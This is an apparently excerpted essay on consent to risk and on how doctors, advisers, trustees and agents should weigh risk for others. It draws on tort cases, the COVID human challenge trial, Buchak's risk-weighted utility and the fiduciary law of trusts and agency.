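English law has a defence, *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to a willing person"), for people who cause harm to someone who accepted the risk. E-Law Resources' *Smith v Baker & Sons [1891] AC 325* describes a case about the limits of this defence. Smith's job was to hold a drill in place while two other men took turns hitting it with a hammer. Beside them, other workers loaded stones into a steam crane, which swung them over the place where he stood. He knew this was dangerous and had complained, but he carried on working. A stone fell and hit him on the head.

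A jury found for Smith, but the Court of Appeal held that he had voluntarily taken the risk. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons [1891] UKHL 2* records that the House of Lords reversed that decision, holding that Smith did not lose his claim merely by continuing to work when he knew of the danger. Whether he had agreed to the risk was a question of fact, and the judges found no evidence that he had. Lord Halsbury thought a jury would have to be satisfied that Smith had consented both to the particular thing that created the danger and to taking the risk upon himself.

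The textbook *Salmond on Torts*, as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, explains that knowing about a danger may be evidence of agreement but is "nothing more". This seems right. Smith's complaints show that he knew about the danger and objected to it. If knowledge amounted to consent, employers could protect themselves by making dangers obvious, and workers who noticed a danger would have weaker claims than workers who didn't.

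Lawyers have disagreed about what the defence does when it succeeds. *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* (1957) describes two views, each with support in the cases. On the first view, a worker who accepts a danger releases his employer from the duty to protect him against it, so the employer has not been negligent. On the second, which rests mainly on the speeches of Lords Halsbury and Herschell in *Smith v Baker*, the question of consent arises only after the worker has proved negligence. If he consented, the employer did something wrong but need not pay damages. The difference matters morally because, on the first view, a worker's consent changes how carefully his employer ought to behave.

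The House of Lords later allowed the defence against George Shatwell, who worked with explosives for the chemical company ICI alongside his brother James. The brothers were waiting for a colleague to fetch wires that would let them test a detonator from a safe distance. George suggested testing it without waiting, James agreed, and the explosion injured them both. George sued ICI for James's part in it. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal had awarded him half his damages, but the Lords held that his consent was a complete defence. George had proposed the risk himself and could have avoided it by waiting a few minutes, whereas Smith had objected to the risk he faced and could be sure of avoiding it only by leaving his job.

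### Infecting volunteers on purpose

On 6 March 2021, researchers in Britain began a human challenge trial, a study in which they would deliberately infect healthy people with the COVID-19 virus. Such a trial is a hard case for consent, because the researchers expose people to a disease to gain knowledge that will mostly benefit others. Trender, Hellyer and colleagues (2024) report on the trial in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*.

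The researchers enrolled 36 people aged 18 to 30 who were unvaccinated and had no known previous infection with the virus. They used blood tests, heart scans and chest X-rays to screen out anyone with a known risk factor for severe illness. All the volunteers gave written consent. They then received a small dose of the virus through the nose and stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days. Six also received the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution. An ethics committee had approved the study, and an independent board monitored its safety.

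Two volunteers turned out to have developed antibodies before the researchers gave them the virus, which left 34 for the analysis. Of these, 18 (about 53%) became infected. One had no symptoms and the others had mild illness. Nobody needed hospital treatment or extra oxygen.

The volunteers also took regular tests of memory, reaction time and reasoning. Those who became infected did slightly worse than the others, relative to their own starting scores, and the difference was still measurable after a year. Trender and colleagues had expected it to disappear by then. The evidence is limited because the groups were small and the final difference was barely statistically significant. No volunteer reported lasting problems with thinking. Still, volunteers in a first trial have to accept the possibility of effects that nobody can yet tell them about. In March 2021 nobody knew of this result, and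 the researchers' best prediction would have been too optimistic. By the standard that applied to the kidney drug, that doesn't invalidate the volunteers' consent, so long as they knew that the long-term effects were uncertain.

Each volunteer could receive up to £4,565 as compensation for time and inconvenience, an amount the researchers calculated from the national living wage and a formula used in British health research. People who worry about larger sums often speak of "undue inducement", meaning an offer so attractive that it stops a person from thinking properly about the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who have examined the idea are mostly less worried, since they think people lose their judgement in this way less often than the objection assumes. A student who understands the danger and joins because she needs the money has not lost her judgement.

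Paying volunteers only for their time also means, oddly, that they take on the danger unpaid. One could argue that they deserve danger money, as some workers do. The best argument against it is probably that high payments would mainly attract people with few other ways to earn as much, who would then carry most of the risk for everyone else. But lower payments would not make the virus safer for those who still joined.

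There is also the question of how much risk researchers may let people accept. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, had proposed limiting it in two ways. Researchers should choose healthy people at relatively low risk of serious illness, such as those aged 20 to 45, and they should choose people who were already likely to meet the virus in daily life. To see how the second condition helps, suppose a volunteer has a 40% chance of catching the virus anyway, the trial has a 53% chance of infecting her, and nobody catches it twice. Then her chances of infection are:

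- Without the trial: 40%
- With the trial: 0.53 + (0.47 × 0.40) ≈ 72%

The trial adds 32 percentage points of risk for someone already at risk, compared with 53 for someone who would otherwise have stayed healthy. But counting only the added risk can make the trial look less dangerous than it should. Ms. Carrion, the janitor whose employers sent her to clean infected rooms without telling her, would have been an excellent candidate by this standard. Researchers could count much of her risk as "already there", even though her employers had wronged her by creating it.

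Defenders of a limit can point out that researchers are responsible for what they do to volunteers, even informed adults who have given permission. If the housemate had been awake and had agreed to a game of Russian roulette, she could not complain that the man had ignored her wishes, but few of us would think he could pull the trigger with a clear conscience. But nobody objects when lifeboat crews accept serious danger to rescue strangers, and a volunteer in a vaccine trial might save far more people. The limit should probably depend on how much good the trial is likely to do and whether researchers could get the same knowledge more safely, which consent alone can't settle.

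Quarantine protects people outside the trial, who have not been asked for their consent. It also shows that withdrawing consent has limits. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees require that participants know they can leave a study at any time without giving a reason. A challenge volunteer who changes her mind after being infected can refuse further tests, but she still has the virus and may infect her family if she goes home.

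### When one refusal would bind everyone

A factory cannot confine its fumes to the neighbours who consent. If it needs everyone's consent, any one neighbour can stop it, and the same is true of roads, airports and power stations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people with such vetoes would block one another and create "a society of stalemates".

Hansson, who proposed judging risks by fair exchange, thinks informed consent is the wrong idea for such decisions, and the veto is only one of his reasons. Another is that nobody can identify precisely whose consent the factory would need. They might include people in the next valley or people who will move to the town in ten years. His most important objection is that consent comes too late. A patient asked for consent can only accept or refuse a treatment that someone else has proposed. Townspeople may want to discuss whether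 the factory should use a different process or be built elsewhere, but a right to refuse the finished plan gives them no part in developing alternatives. He allows that consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, agrees that actual consent is impossible for central decisions that affect large numbers of people, but he still regards the consent of those affected as the most promising justification. He doubts that a government can use justice, rights or efficiency to decide how safe is safe enough. He looks at three weaker forms of consent and at what a reasonable person would agree to, and finds that the more a form of consent could justify, the more controversial it is. His later chapter *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986) asks how regulatory agencies, which must set acceptable levels of risk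 for a divided public, can appeal to the consent of the governed.

One reply to the veto problem is to make consent collective, with each person's say depending on how much she has at stake. A family living beside the factory fence would have more say than someone who occasionally smells the fumes, and people facing a grave enough danger might keep a veto. This is more realistic than giving everyone a veto, and it can give people a role in shaping the plan. But a family that loses the vote still hasn't consented to the fumes. Someone also has to measure the stakes, and if two families live equally close to the fence but one is much more afraid of a rare explosion, it is unclear whether that family has more at stake or only a different attitude to risk.

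Another reply appeals to what people would agree to under fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society before knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi's people know how likely they are to end up in each position, and they choose the rules with the highest expected utility. Rawls's people have no idea of the odds, and they choose the rules that make the worst position as good as possible. The two groups could easily disagree about the factory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also doubtful that imagining oneself without an identity helps with actual risks, because not knowing who one will be is very different from not knowing whether a tank will leak.

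Appeals to hypothetical consent do seem to capture something, since a person who refuses a rule that is fair to everyone has less of a complaint than someone who refuses an unfair one. But that difference comes from the fairness of the rule. A resident who has said no to the factory would not become willing if we proved that he would have said yes in Rawls's or Harsanyi's position. It would be more honest to tell him that there are good enough reasons to go ahead without his consent. Most people already accept that some public decisions don't need each citizen's permission, such as changes to traffic rules that affect how many people die.

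### Agreeing to choices that nobody can describe yet

A woman of 75 gives her nephew authority to manage her savings. Neither knows what decisions he will face in five years, and some of the funds he will consider don't yet exist. If he later puts a tenth of her money into one of these new funds and loses it, did she consent to that risk?

A woman who gives a man her savings to invest can't consent to the risk of a particular later investment in the way a patient consents to an operation, because nobody could have described it to her when she handed over the money. She agreed that he would choose for her, within whatever limits the two of them understood. That agreement covers losses from ordinary bad luck when he is pursuing her purposes, but it doesn't let him use the money for his own. If she gave him the money to provide an income for her old age, he may buy shares that later fall, but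 he may not lend it all to a friend's restaurant, even if the two investments are equally risky.

In medicine, too, people can consent in advance to things not yet specified. Since 2018, American regulations have let people who give blood for one study agree to its use in any future study. Without such an agreement, consent to one study may not cover the next. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a later study of the British challenge volunteers, excluded one of them for lack of consent. Bioethicists usually dislike carte blanche consent, in which a patient agrees in advance to whatever her doctor thinks appropriate. Yet many patients would prefer their doctors to make certain decisions, and it would be strange to force choices on them in the name of autonomy.

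The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise that it calls a "waiveable waiver", in which the patient asks the doctor to decide for her unless she says she wants to take over again. This seems much easier to accept than a permanent handover, which is one reason many people think no one can sign away the right to leave a medical trial. A patient can withdraw her consent to treatment simply because she has changed her mind, unlike someone who has signed a contract to sell a car.

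The power to revoke matters more when an agent makes many choices, because small risks add up. Suppose the nephew makes 50 investments, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious loss. His aunt might accept any one of them without much thought, but the chance of at least one serious loss is 1 − 0.99^50, or nearly 40%. She probably wasn't thinking of that figure when she signed. But she doesn't have to foresee it all at the start if she can watch how he chooses and withdraw his authority when he takes more risk than she likes.

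Whether she can easily dismiss him also affects what her silence shows. If she reads his monthly reports and could dismiss him with a phone call, leaving him in charge is some evidence that she accepts how he invests. It is no evidence if he never tells her what he is doing, or if dismissing him would mean losing the only relative who drives her to hospital. In the second case she is closer to Smith under the crane, because she may know exactly what risks he is taking and object to all of them. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that he has power over her even if he invests well.

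If a woman authorizes a man to invest her money, revoking his authority cannot recover what he has already lost, and it may come too late if he can make 50 investments in an afternoon. If she develops dementia, she will no longer be able to judge his choices or dismiss him, just when she needs his help most. She may have given him the authority precisely because she was afraid of that, and he can then rely on her earlier agreement that he should choose. But if she never told him how much risk to take, he still has to decide whether to be as cautious as she was or as bold as he would be with his own money.

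## Whose attitude to risk should guide the choice?

Suppose the nephew knows exactly what his aunt wants her money for, and they agree about the odds of every investment he considers. He still has to decide whether to give the bad outcomes as much weight as she does, as much as he would for himself, or as much as morality prescribes for anyone in his position. Expressing caution as a number makes these options easier to compare.

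### Putting a number on caution

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the theory that Buchak defends, scores an option by starting from its worst outcome. The person will get at least that much, so it counts in full. Each improvement on it then counts according to the chance of getting at least that improvement, but people may differ in how heavily they weigh the same chance. A risk function, r(p), turns each probability p into a weight. If an option has outcomes with utilities u₁ (the worst) to uₙ (the best) and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its score is:

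REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Utility here measures only how much the person values an outcome. The weight r(p) must be 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it can never fall as the probability p rises. If r(p) = p, the weights are the probabilities, and the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement has a weight of only 0.25, so the person is risk-averse. If r(p) = √p, the same chance has a weight of about 0.71, so the person is risk-seeking.

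In Thoma's example, Treatment 1 costs the patient 2 years of life for certain, and Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of costing her 18. The worst outcome of Treatment 2 is therefore −18, and she has a 90% chance of improving on it by 18 years. If her risk function is p², that chance weighs 0.9² = 0.81, and the scores are:

- Treatment 1: −2
- Treatment 2: −18 + (0.81 × 18) = −3.42

She takes Treatment 1, although its expected loss is larger (2 years against 1.8). For her, Treatment 2 is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain.

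A patient can be much less cautious than this and still refuse Treatment 2. The treatments are equally good for a patient who gives the 90% chance a weight of 16/18, or about 0.889, and anyone who gives it less weight will prefer Treatment 1. A risk-neutral doctor and a barely risk-averse patient could therefore disagree about what to do. If the doctor's preference prevailed, the barely risk-averse patient would be only slightly worse off by her own judgment, whereas the patient with the p² function would be worse off by the equivalent of 1.42 years.

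### Use her attitude, your own or a prescribed one?

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* sets out three answers to whose attitude to risk an agent should use. On the permissive answer, the doctor may use any reasonable attitude, including his own, so he may give the patient either treatment. On the required answer, everyone must use one particular attitude when choosing for others. If that attitude is risk neutrality, the doctor must give the patient Treatment 2, whatever she would have preferred. On the deferential answer, he must use the patient's attitude, so he must give her Treatment 1.

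Intuition doesn't settle the question. Buchak thinks that when we know another person's attitude to risk, we consider ourselves bound by it. Thoma reports that the philosopher Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves, even if their own choice would have been rational and fully informed. Thoma adds that people in experiments neither consistently defer to others' attitudes nor consistently choose more cautiously for them, so only the permissive answer avoids implying that people regularly fail in their duties.

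Thoma finds two main arguments for deference in the literature. The first is based on the patient's interests. If a person's attitude to risk helps to determine which gambles are good for her, Treatment 1 is better for the cautious patient, and a doctor who wants what is best for her should choose it. The second is based on autonomy. The patient would ordinarily have made the choice herself, and a doctor who uses his own attitude to risk instead of hers treats her as if she were not entitled to make it.

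These arguments lead to different conclusions when someone's attitude is unreasonable. The woman who never leaves home by car may be acting against her own interests, but it is still her life. Buchak leaves open whether an agent should defer to such attitudes. She also leaves open whether the agent must know the principal's attitude in general, in the relevant area of life, or towards the particular choice. This matters in practice because a man who climbs mountains at weekends may be very cautious about surgery.

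Bovens defends the permissive answer by arguing that the agent will feel responsible if things go badly. A doctor might refuse to gamble with 18 years of a patient's life because he could not bear to have them lost "on my watch". Thoma points out that Bovens can't just be counting the doctor's distress as one of the bad outcomes, since the doctor would then be choosing partly for his own sake. Bovens must mean that the doctor's sense of responsibility shows that he is entitled to decide which attitude to risk guides the choice. But if he is, Thoma sees no reason why he should only be allowed to be more cautious than the patient. A bold doctor could equally give Treatment 2 to a patient who dreads it.

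Responsibility seems to give an agent a reason to turn down the role. A surgeon who finds an operation too dangerous may tell a bold patient to look for someone else. But an unconscious patient can't do that, and if the surgeon knows that the patient would have wanted to take the risk, the surgeon's own discomfort seems a poor reason not to operate.

Few writers explicitly defend a prescribed attitude to risk when the agent knows the principal's own attitude. Zhao's argument for always maximising expected value would support one, but Thoma's patient has little reason to accept a policy whose benefits come over many different decisions. Most defenders of a prescribed attitude are concerned with cases where the agent doesn't know what risks the principal would accept and can't easily find out.

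### When nobody knows what she would risk

Under Buchak's risk principle, an agent who knows the principal's attitude to risk should use it. Otherwise she should choose as if the principal had the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. If the reasonable risk functions ranged from √p to p², for example, she would use p², because it gives every uncertain improvement the least weight.

In Buchak's example of the hurt shoulder, heat is the gamble and ice is the safe choice. She says one should apply ice if a spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely, but heat if a pulled muscle is unlikely enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heat scores 0 for a spasm and −8 for a pulled muscle, while ice scores −5 for a spasm and −4 for a pulled muscle. A risk-neutral agent would apply heat if the chance of a spasm was above about 44%. An agent using p² would do so only if it was above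 about 63%. The principle therefore changes the decision only when the chance of a spasm is between those two figures, and it never requires an agent to think solely about the worst case.

Buchak contrasts deciding whether to give a stranger a dangerous treatment with buying ice cream for an acquaintance who may prefer chocolate or vanilla. If most people like chocolate, that is a reason to buy chocolate, even though many prefer vanilla. But if most people would accept the treatment and a sizeable minority would refuse it, she doesn't think the majority's view is a strong enough reason to impose it on a stranger, because the default when we don't know someone's attitude to risk is to be cautious. There is no similar default for tastes.

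Buchak's 2017 article offers a justification for making caution the default, although Thoma complains that Buchak doesn't justify the asymmetry. When a person ends up worse off than he would have on another choice, the agent owes him an explanation, and Buchak thinks it must be a stronger one if he is in one of the worse situations. If the agent applied ice and the problem was a spasm, she can tell him that heat might have caused intense pain. If she applied heat and it was a pulled muscle, she can only tell him that heat might have cured him, which seems irresponsible. Knowing his attitude to risk changes this, because she can then tell him that the risk was worth it to him.

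A carpool example makes the asymmetry look plausible. A woman is about to drive three colleagues to work when she finds that the back seatbelts are broken. If she drives anyway, everyone will almost certainly arrive safely and on time, whereas taking the bus will make them an hour late. She would take the risk herself, but she doesn't know whether her colleagues would. An injured passenger could fairly ask why she had thought saving an hour was worth the danger, while a bold passenger who arrived late would have much less to complain about.

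But the carpool isn't a very good test of the principle. An injury is so much worse than a late start that even a risk-neutral driver might choose the bus. The driver is responsible for the condition of her car, and she can ask her passengers what they want. A better test would involve a gamble that is at least as good on average as the safe option, and a principal whom the agent can't ask.

We can build one from an example in Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. A young woman values being a successful musician at 10, being a successful lawyer at 1 and failing at either career at 0. She has a 99% chance of success if she goes to law school and a 10% chance if she goes to music school. The two options score as follows:

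| Risk function | Law school | Music school |
|---|---|---|
| p² (risk-averse) | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| p (risk-neutral) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| √p (risk-seeking) | 0.99 | 3.16 |

In Buchak's example, the woman chooses for herself. Suppose instead that she is unreachable at sea, both offers expire tonight, and her uncle must accept one without knowing how she feels about risk. If the reasonable attitudes are the three in the table, he should choose law school under the risk principle. But if she turns out to be bold, he has turned down an option she considers three times as good. She could fault him for that, even if she becomes a successful lawyer and never has to worry about money.

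Buchak could answer that a cautious niece who failed as a musician would have a stronger complaint. I doubt this is true of every such pair. On these scores, a cautious niece loses about 0.88 by going to music school, and a bold niece loses about 2.17 by going to law school. It isn't clear that we can compare the scores of people with different attitudes in this way, but given these figures, I find it hard to deny that someone could reasonably fault an agent for being too cautious. It seems safer to say that an agent who doesn't know the principal's attitude to risk should lean towards caution, and lean further when the bad outcome is a disaster the principal could not recover from.

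The losses from excess caution also accumulate when an agent makes many choices for the same person. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with one that pays $4 however the coin lands. An agent using the risk function p² scores the first at 2.5 and takes the $4. Over 100 flips, always taking the $4 yields $400, while always taking the risky flip yields about $500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of ending up with under $400. Buchak advises evaluating the whole series together, and then nearly everyone prefers the risky flips. A trustee would therefore misuse the risk principle by applying it separately to each small investment.

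In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, Zhou (2026) makes the rule depend on how often the agent makes that kind of choice. Zhou agrees that agents must defer to the other person's attitude to risk when they know it. When they don't, they must maximise expected utility if they make that kind of choice often. If the choice is rare, they may use any reasonable attitude to risk when it affects few people, but must avoid risk when it affects many. This rule would let the uncle choose music school. It would also let a passer-by apply heat to a stranger's shoulder on a hunch, which is harder to accept.

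The risk principle faces a different problem when the safe option is terrible. For example, an unconscious man could have one of two operations, whose outcomes are scored on a scale where a minimally decent life is 10. The first will certainly leave him at 4. The second gives him a 30% chance of 12 and otherwise leaves him at 0, for an average of only 3.6. A cautious agent and a risk-neutral one would both choose the first, even though it guarantees that he never has a minimally decent life.

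In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht argues that an agent may sometimes gamble in a case like this, even though the gamble is worse on average. She looks for a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turned out, and thinks it is easier to find when he is vulnerable and has only bad options. According to Thoma, Hecht's argument applies when the gamble might lift someone to the minimally decent life he is entitled to. The agent could tell the unlucky man that the safe operation would not have given him such a life either. This is a real justification, but it weakens as the safe option gets closer to 10.

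Thoma contrasts Hecht with Jonker, who thinks the vulnerability of people affected by development policy is an especially strong reason for caution on their behalf. Hecht and Jonker may each be right about different people. A farmer whose harvest is just enough to feed her family could lose a decent life by gambling on a new crop, but for a farmer whose family is already starving, the gamble might be the only way to get a decent life. An agent who knows nothing about a person's attitude to risk may still know which of these positions she is in.

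Buchak has since given another defence of default caution. On this view, a risky choice distributes good and bad luck among a person's possible future selves, and an agent should be especially concerned for the self who would be worst off. Thoma replies that this self would be just as badly off if the agent knew that the person liked taking risks, so the argument seems to support caution even against the person's known wishes. One possible answer, suggested by Buchak's 2017 article, is that a person may trade the prospects of one possible self for those of another, but nobody else may make that trade for him unless he chooses it.

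Buchak also uses the principle in a larger argument about how a society should distribute benefits. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that this argument leads to choices that every rational individual would oppose, and Weithman (2025) rejects two of its assumptions in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*. Neither criticism shows that an agent should be less cautious when choosing for a single stranger.

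### The adviser who gambles and wins

A cautious woman has £100,000 in savings and values every pound equally. Her financial adviser puts all of it into a venture that is equally likely to leave her with £150,000 or £70,000. The venture is worth £110,000 on average, but her risk function is p², so the adviser knows she would value it at £70,000 + (0.25 × £80,000) = £90,000 and leave her money where it was. The venture succeeds, and she hears about it only when the £150,000 arrives. Did she lose anything?

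Thoma asks the same question about a cautious patient whose doctor picks Treatment 2 and who then loses no years. She answers that it depends on what kind of attitude an attitude to risk is.

Buchak thinks a person's attitude to risk concerns means. The client's ends are the things she wants the money for, and her caution is only her way of pursuing them. If Buchak is right, the adviser pursued the client's ends in a way she would not have chosen, but she got everything she wanted. Other decision theorists think people also value chances for their own sake. Stefánsson and Bradley think the client can want a secure prospect just as she can want a house, and Paul Weirich thinks she can dislike the riskiness of an option in itself. If they are right, the adviser took away something she valued, and the extra £50,000 only compensates her for it.

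This matters most to people who defend deference as good for the principal. If she values security for its own sake, giving her security is part of doing her good, and the interests argument covers attitudes to risk as well as outcomes. If her caution is only a means, Thoma thinks that argument fails, because an adviser who shares her ends and uses any reasonable attitude to risk is already pursuing her good. Nebel and Buchak, whose work Thoma cites, go further. They hold that when reasonable attitudes disagree about two gambles, there is no fact about which is better for the person, whatever her own attitude is.

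The autonomy argument might survive, since people may be entitled to decide both what their ends are and how others pursue those ends for them. Thoma tests this with a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. A friend who brought her the right-hand one would hardly be disrespecting her. If caution were only a habit like that, nobody would have to respect it, but it may be part of someone's character or a settled decision about how to live, as Murray and Buchak have argued.

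The client's caution seems much more like a settled decision than the shopper's habit. She can give reasons for it and may have planned her retirement around it, and she would have had to live on £70,000 if the venture had failed. That gives her a complaint even if Buchak is right about means and ends. The man who played Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate wronged her although he took nothing from her, just as the adviser took nothing from the client. The client also gave the adviser her savings on some understanding of what he would do with them, and he knowingly broke that understanding.

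The doctor's case is less clear if the patient never chose him or gave him any instructions. Whether he has any reason to defer to her may then depend on the answer to Thoma's question about means and ends. Both accounts may also be true of the same patient, in which case her doctor should respect her wish for a secure prospect but need not copy her method of weighing chances. As Thoma notes, the two would be hard to tell apart in practice.

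### What should a doctor defer to?

Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, tries to settle the medical question without deciding what attitudes to risk are. In his example, a patient has either an almost harmless condition or a severely disabling one. A drug cures only the disabling condition and has unpleasant side effects in everybody. With the drug, the patient is certain to have side effects but no serious symptoms, while without it he will have either no trouble or a terrible illness. The cautious choice is to treat him, so a doctor who prescribes nothing in order to be safe may be risking his health.

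Doctors already accept that they should defer to patients about how good or bad the outcomes are. Makins argues that their reasons, autonomy and beneficence (the duty to promote a patient's well-being), also support deferring to patients' attitudes to risk. A doctor who tries to choose as the patient would have chosen has to consider what risks the patient would have taken. And if patients' preferences make up their well-being or are good evidence of it, there seems to be no reason to count their preferences about outcomes but ignore those about risk.

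Makins then raises two objections to his own view. The first draws on Buchak's account, which treats attitudes to risk as means to a person's ends. Doctors don't seem bound to adopt their patients' means. Some patients decide by listing pros and cons, for example, and nobody thinks their doctors have to write lists too. The second objection involves patients who dislike their own attitudes to risk. One patient always takes the safe option but wishes she didn't, because she misses out on things she wants. Another habitually gambles and thinks himself a fool for it. It would be strange for a doctor choosing for these patients to adopt attitudes they want to lose.

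His solution is to defer to the attitude that a patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one his behaviour shows. This deals with the two unhappy patients, and Makins thinks it also answers Buchak. Even if caution is not itself a desire, a patient can have desires about it, such as wanting his doctor to be cautious for him. Deferring in this way also helps with the client who might prefer a bolder adviser, since the adviser would adopt the attitude she wants used on her behalf.

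Makins suspects that Buchak is wrong anyway. He told Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, that medical options are unusually concrete, and that patients who prefer riskier or safer options seem to be expressing desires about those options. But a patient who saw caution only as a sensible means to an end would also prefer the safer option, so the preference alone can't show which view is correct.

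The refinement makes deference harder to practise. A doctor can ask a patient which treatment he wants, but she may struggle to find out what attitude to risk he would endorse after reflection, and he may never have thought about it. It is also unclear where reflection should stop, since the cautious patient may wish both that she were bolder and that she could accept herself as she is.

The principle could also lead to paternalism. If a patient asks for Treatment 1, a doctor might give her Treatment 2 because she once said she was too timid. The principle should therefore apply only where the doctor has to choose for the patient. A competent patient who has made a decision has the final say, even if she dislikes the attitude to risk behind it. Her doctor can use her attitude on reflection to advise her, but not to overrule her.

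*Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* (2023) argues that deferring to attitudes to risk is especially fraught in mental healthcare. For example, a man in a manic episode who wants to stop his medication may completely endorse his own boldness and say that he has never seen his life so clearly. A month later, he may be horrified by that boldness. Makins's principle needs a way to decide which of these reflections counts, and choosing the one he has when he is well relies on a judgement about his health that he disputes. Makins responds to the commentaries in *Defending deference* (2023), where he maintains that autonomy and beneficence support deferring to the attitudes that patients endorse on reflection.

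Even a patient who is well and has thought about it may call herself cautious without making clear what she is cautious about. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes several reasons for disliking a gamble. Some people dislike not knowing the odds, while others care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about gaining the best ones. A patient of the first kind might accept Treatment 2, with its known 10% chance, and refuse an experimental drug that is probably safer, while a patient of the second kind might do the reverse. Other people disregard very improbable outcomes altogether, so hearing from a surgeon about a one-in-a-million complication would not affect their decision.

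Asking people about the choice at hand is therefore more useful than asking how bold they are in general. Before an operation, a surgeon can tell a patient that she may find a growth beside a major blood vessel, that removing it would probably cure him but might kill him, and that leaving it would certainly give him a few more years. If she asks what he would want her to do, she may not need a theory of his attitude to risk. If she didn't ask and finds the growth while he is under anaesthetic, she can still speak to his wife in the waiting room, but she has to know whether she may rely on the wife's account of what he would have risked or must decide for herself what is best for him.

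## What do law, medicine and finance require of people who act for others?

Whether the surgeon may rely on the wife's account depends on where she operates. In England, the surgeon should ask the wife if there is time, but the surgeon makes the decision and must do what is best for the patient. In much of the United States, the wife would decide, and she would have to choose what her husband would have wanted, as far as she knew.

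Many people who act for others are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to be loyal and careful. But loyalty and care don't determine how much risk to take, since a loyal and careful doctor could choose either treatment in Thoma's example. The rules for doctors, trustees, stockbrokers and parents deal with this in different ways.

### Agents who take instructions

Lawyers use the word "agent" for only some of the people who choose for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. The nephew who manages his aunt's savings is an agent. A surgeon operating on an unconscious stranger is not, and neither is a computer program, according to a textbook by Kleinberger (2011).

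An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within his authority and follow her lawful instructions. He has authority for an act if, when he does it, he reasonably believes from what she has communicated to him that she wants him to do it. Because the test concerns her wishes, he can lack authority for an act that most people would think sensible. If the aunt tells her nephew to put everything into one oil well, he can warn her or resign, but he can't quietly buy government bonds instead. If she tells him to buy only bonds, he can't buy shares, even if they will probably earn her more. Agency law sets no general limit on the risk he may take for her, so how much he may take depends on her attitude to risk.

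He also owes her a duty of care. Nebraska's statute on powers of attorney, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The duty mostly concerns how he carries out the task. He should read the oil company's accounts before he buys, but a careful agent may still make a very risky purchase if the principal wants it.

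The aunt never told her nephew how much risk to take. Under the Nebraska statute, he must act according to her reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise in her best interest. If she kept her money in a savings account for forty years, he has good evidence of what she expects. If he knows nothing about her attitude to risk, he has to work out what is best for her, and the statute has no formula for that. The statute doesn't require him in either case to invest as boldly as he would for himself.

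The law is stricter about conflicts of interest than about risk. If the nephew wants to lend his aunt's money to his own company, he needs her consent, and he must first tell her every fact he knows, or should know, that would reasonably affect her judgement. She can consent to a particular loan, or to a specified type of transaction that they could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, but she can't give him general permission to be disloyal.

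The aunt can almost always dismiss her nephew, even if she promised not to. Under the Restatement, his authority also ends if she permanently loses the capacity to decide and he has notice of it, unless a written document provides otherwise. If she has signed a document that keeps his authority in force and then develops dementia, somebody else will have to notice if he invests badly.

### From the prudent man to the prudent investor

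In a trust, one person, the settlor, gives property to a trustee to manage for the beneficiaries. The trustee could therefore consider the settlor's attitude to risk, the beneficiaries' or his own. An American court faced this question in 1830, in a case about a man who left $50,000 in trust to support his widow. After her death, the capital would go to Harvard College and the Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees invested in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares fell, and the college and the hospital asked the court to make the trustees pay for the loss.

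The court refused. In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, Judge Putnam pointed out that banks fail, land loses value and governments run into trouble after wars. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. He held that a trustee should observe how prudent people manage their own permanent savings, considering the probable income and safety of the capital. This became known as the prudent man rule.

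Putnam also thought the trustees could reasonably ask what the settlor would have done. The settlor had made his fortune by careful calculation, and in his last few years he had put nearly half his property into manufacturing shares. But the trustees could follow his attitude to risk only as far as it was prudent. Putnam said that if the settlor had habitually played lotteries, the trustees could not have bought tickets, however lucky he had been.

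A trustee can't simply defer to the beneficiaries either, because they may want different things. The widow stood to gain from high dividends, while the college and the hospital needed the capital to last beyond her death. Putnam gives the example of a company that pays large dividends but will cease to exist at about the time the widow dies. Its shares might suit her very well but would leave nothing for the college and the hospital.

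Judges in New York were much less tolerant of risk. A man had left $15,000 to each of his children, and his executors bought shares in railways, a canal company and a bank. In *King v Talbot* (1869), Judge Woodruff accepted that prudent people put their own capital at risk in this way, but held that "in the affairs of a trust they may not". The children could reject the investments and claim their money with interest. Woodruff even thought a beneficiary could keep the unauthorised investments that had done well and reject the others. Under this rule, a trustee who bought shares would have to cover any losses and could keep none of the gains, so he had a strong reason to avoid shares.

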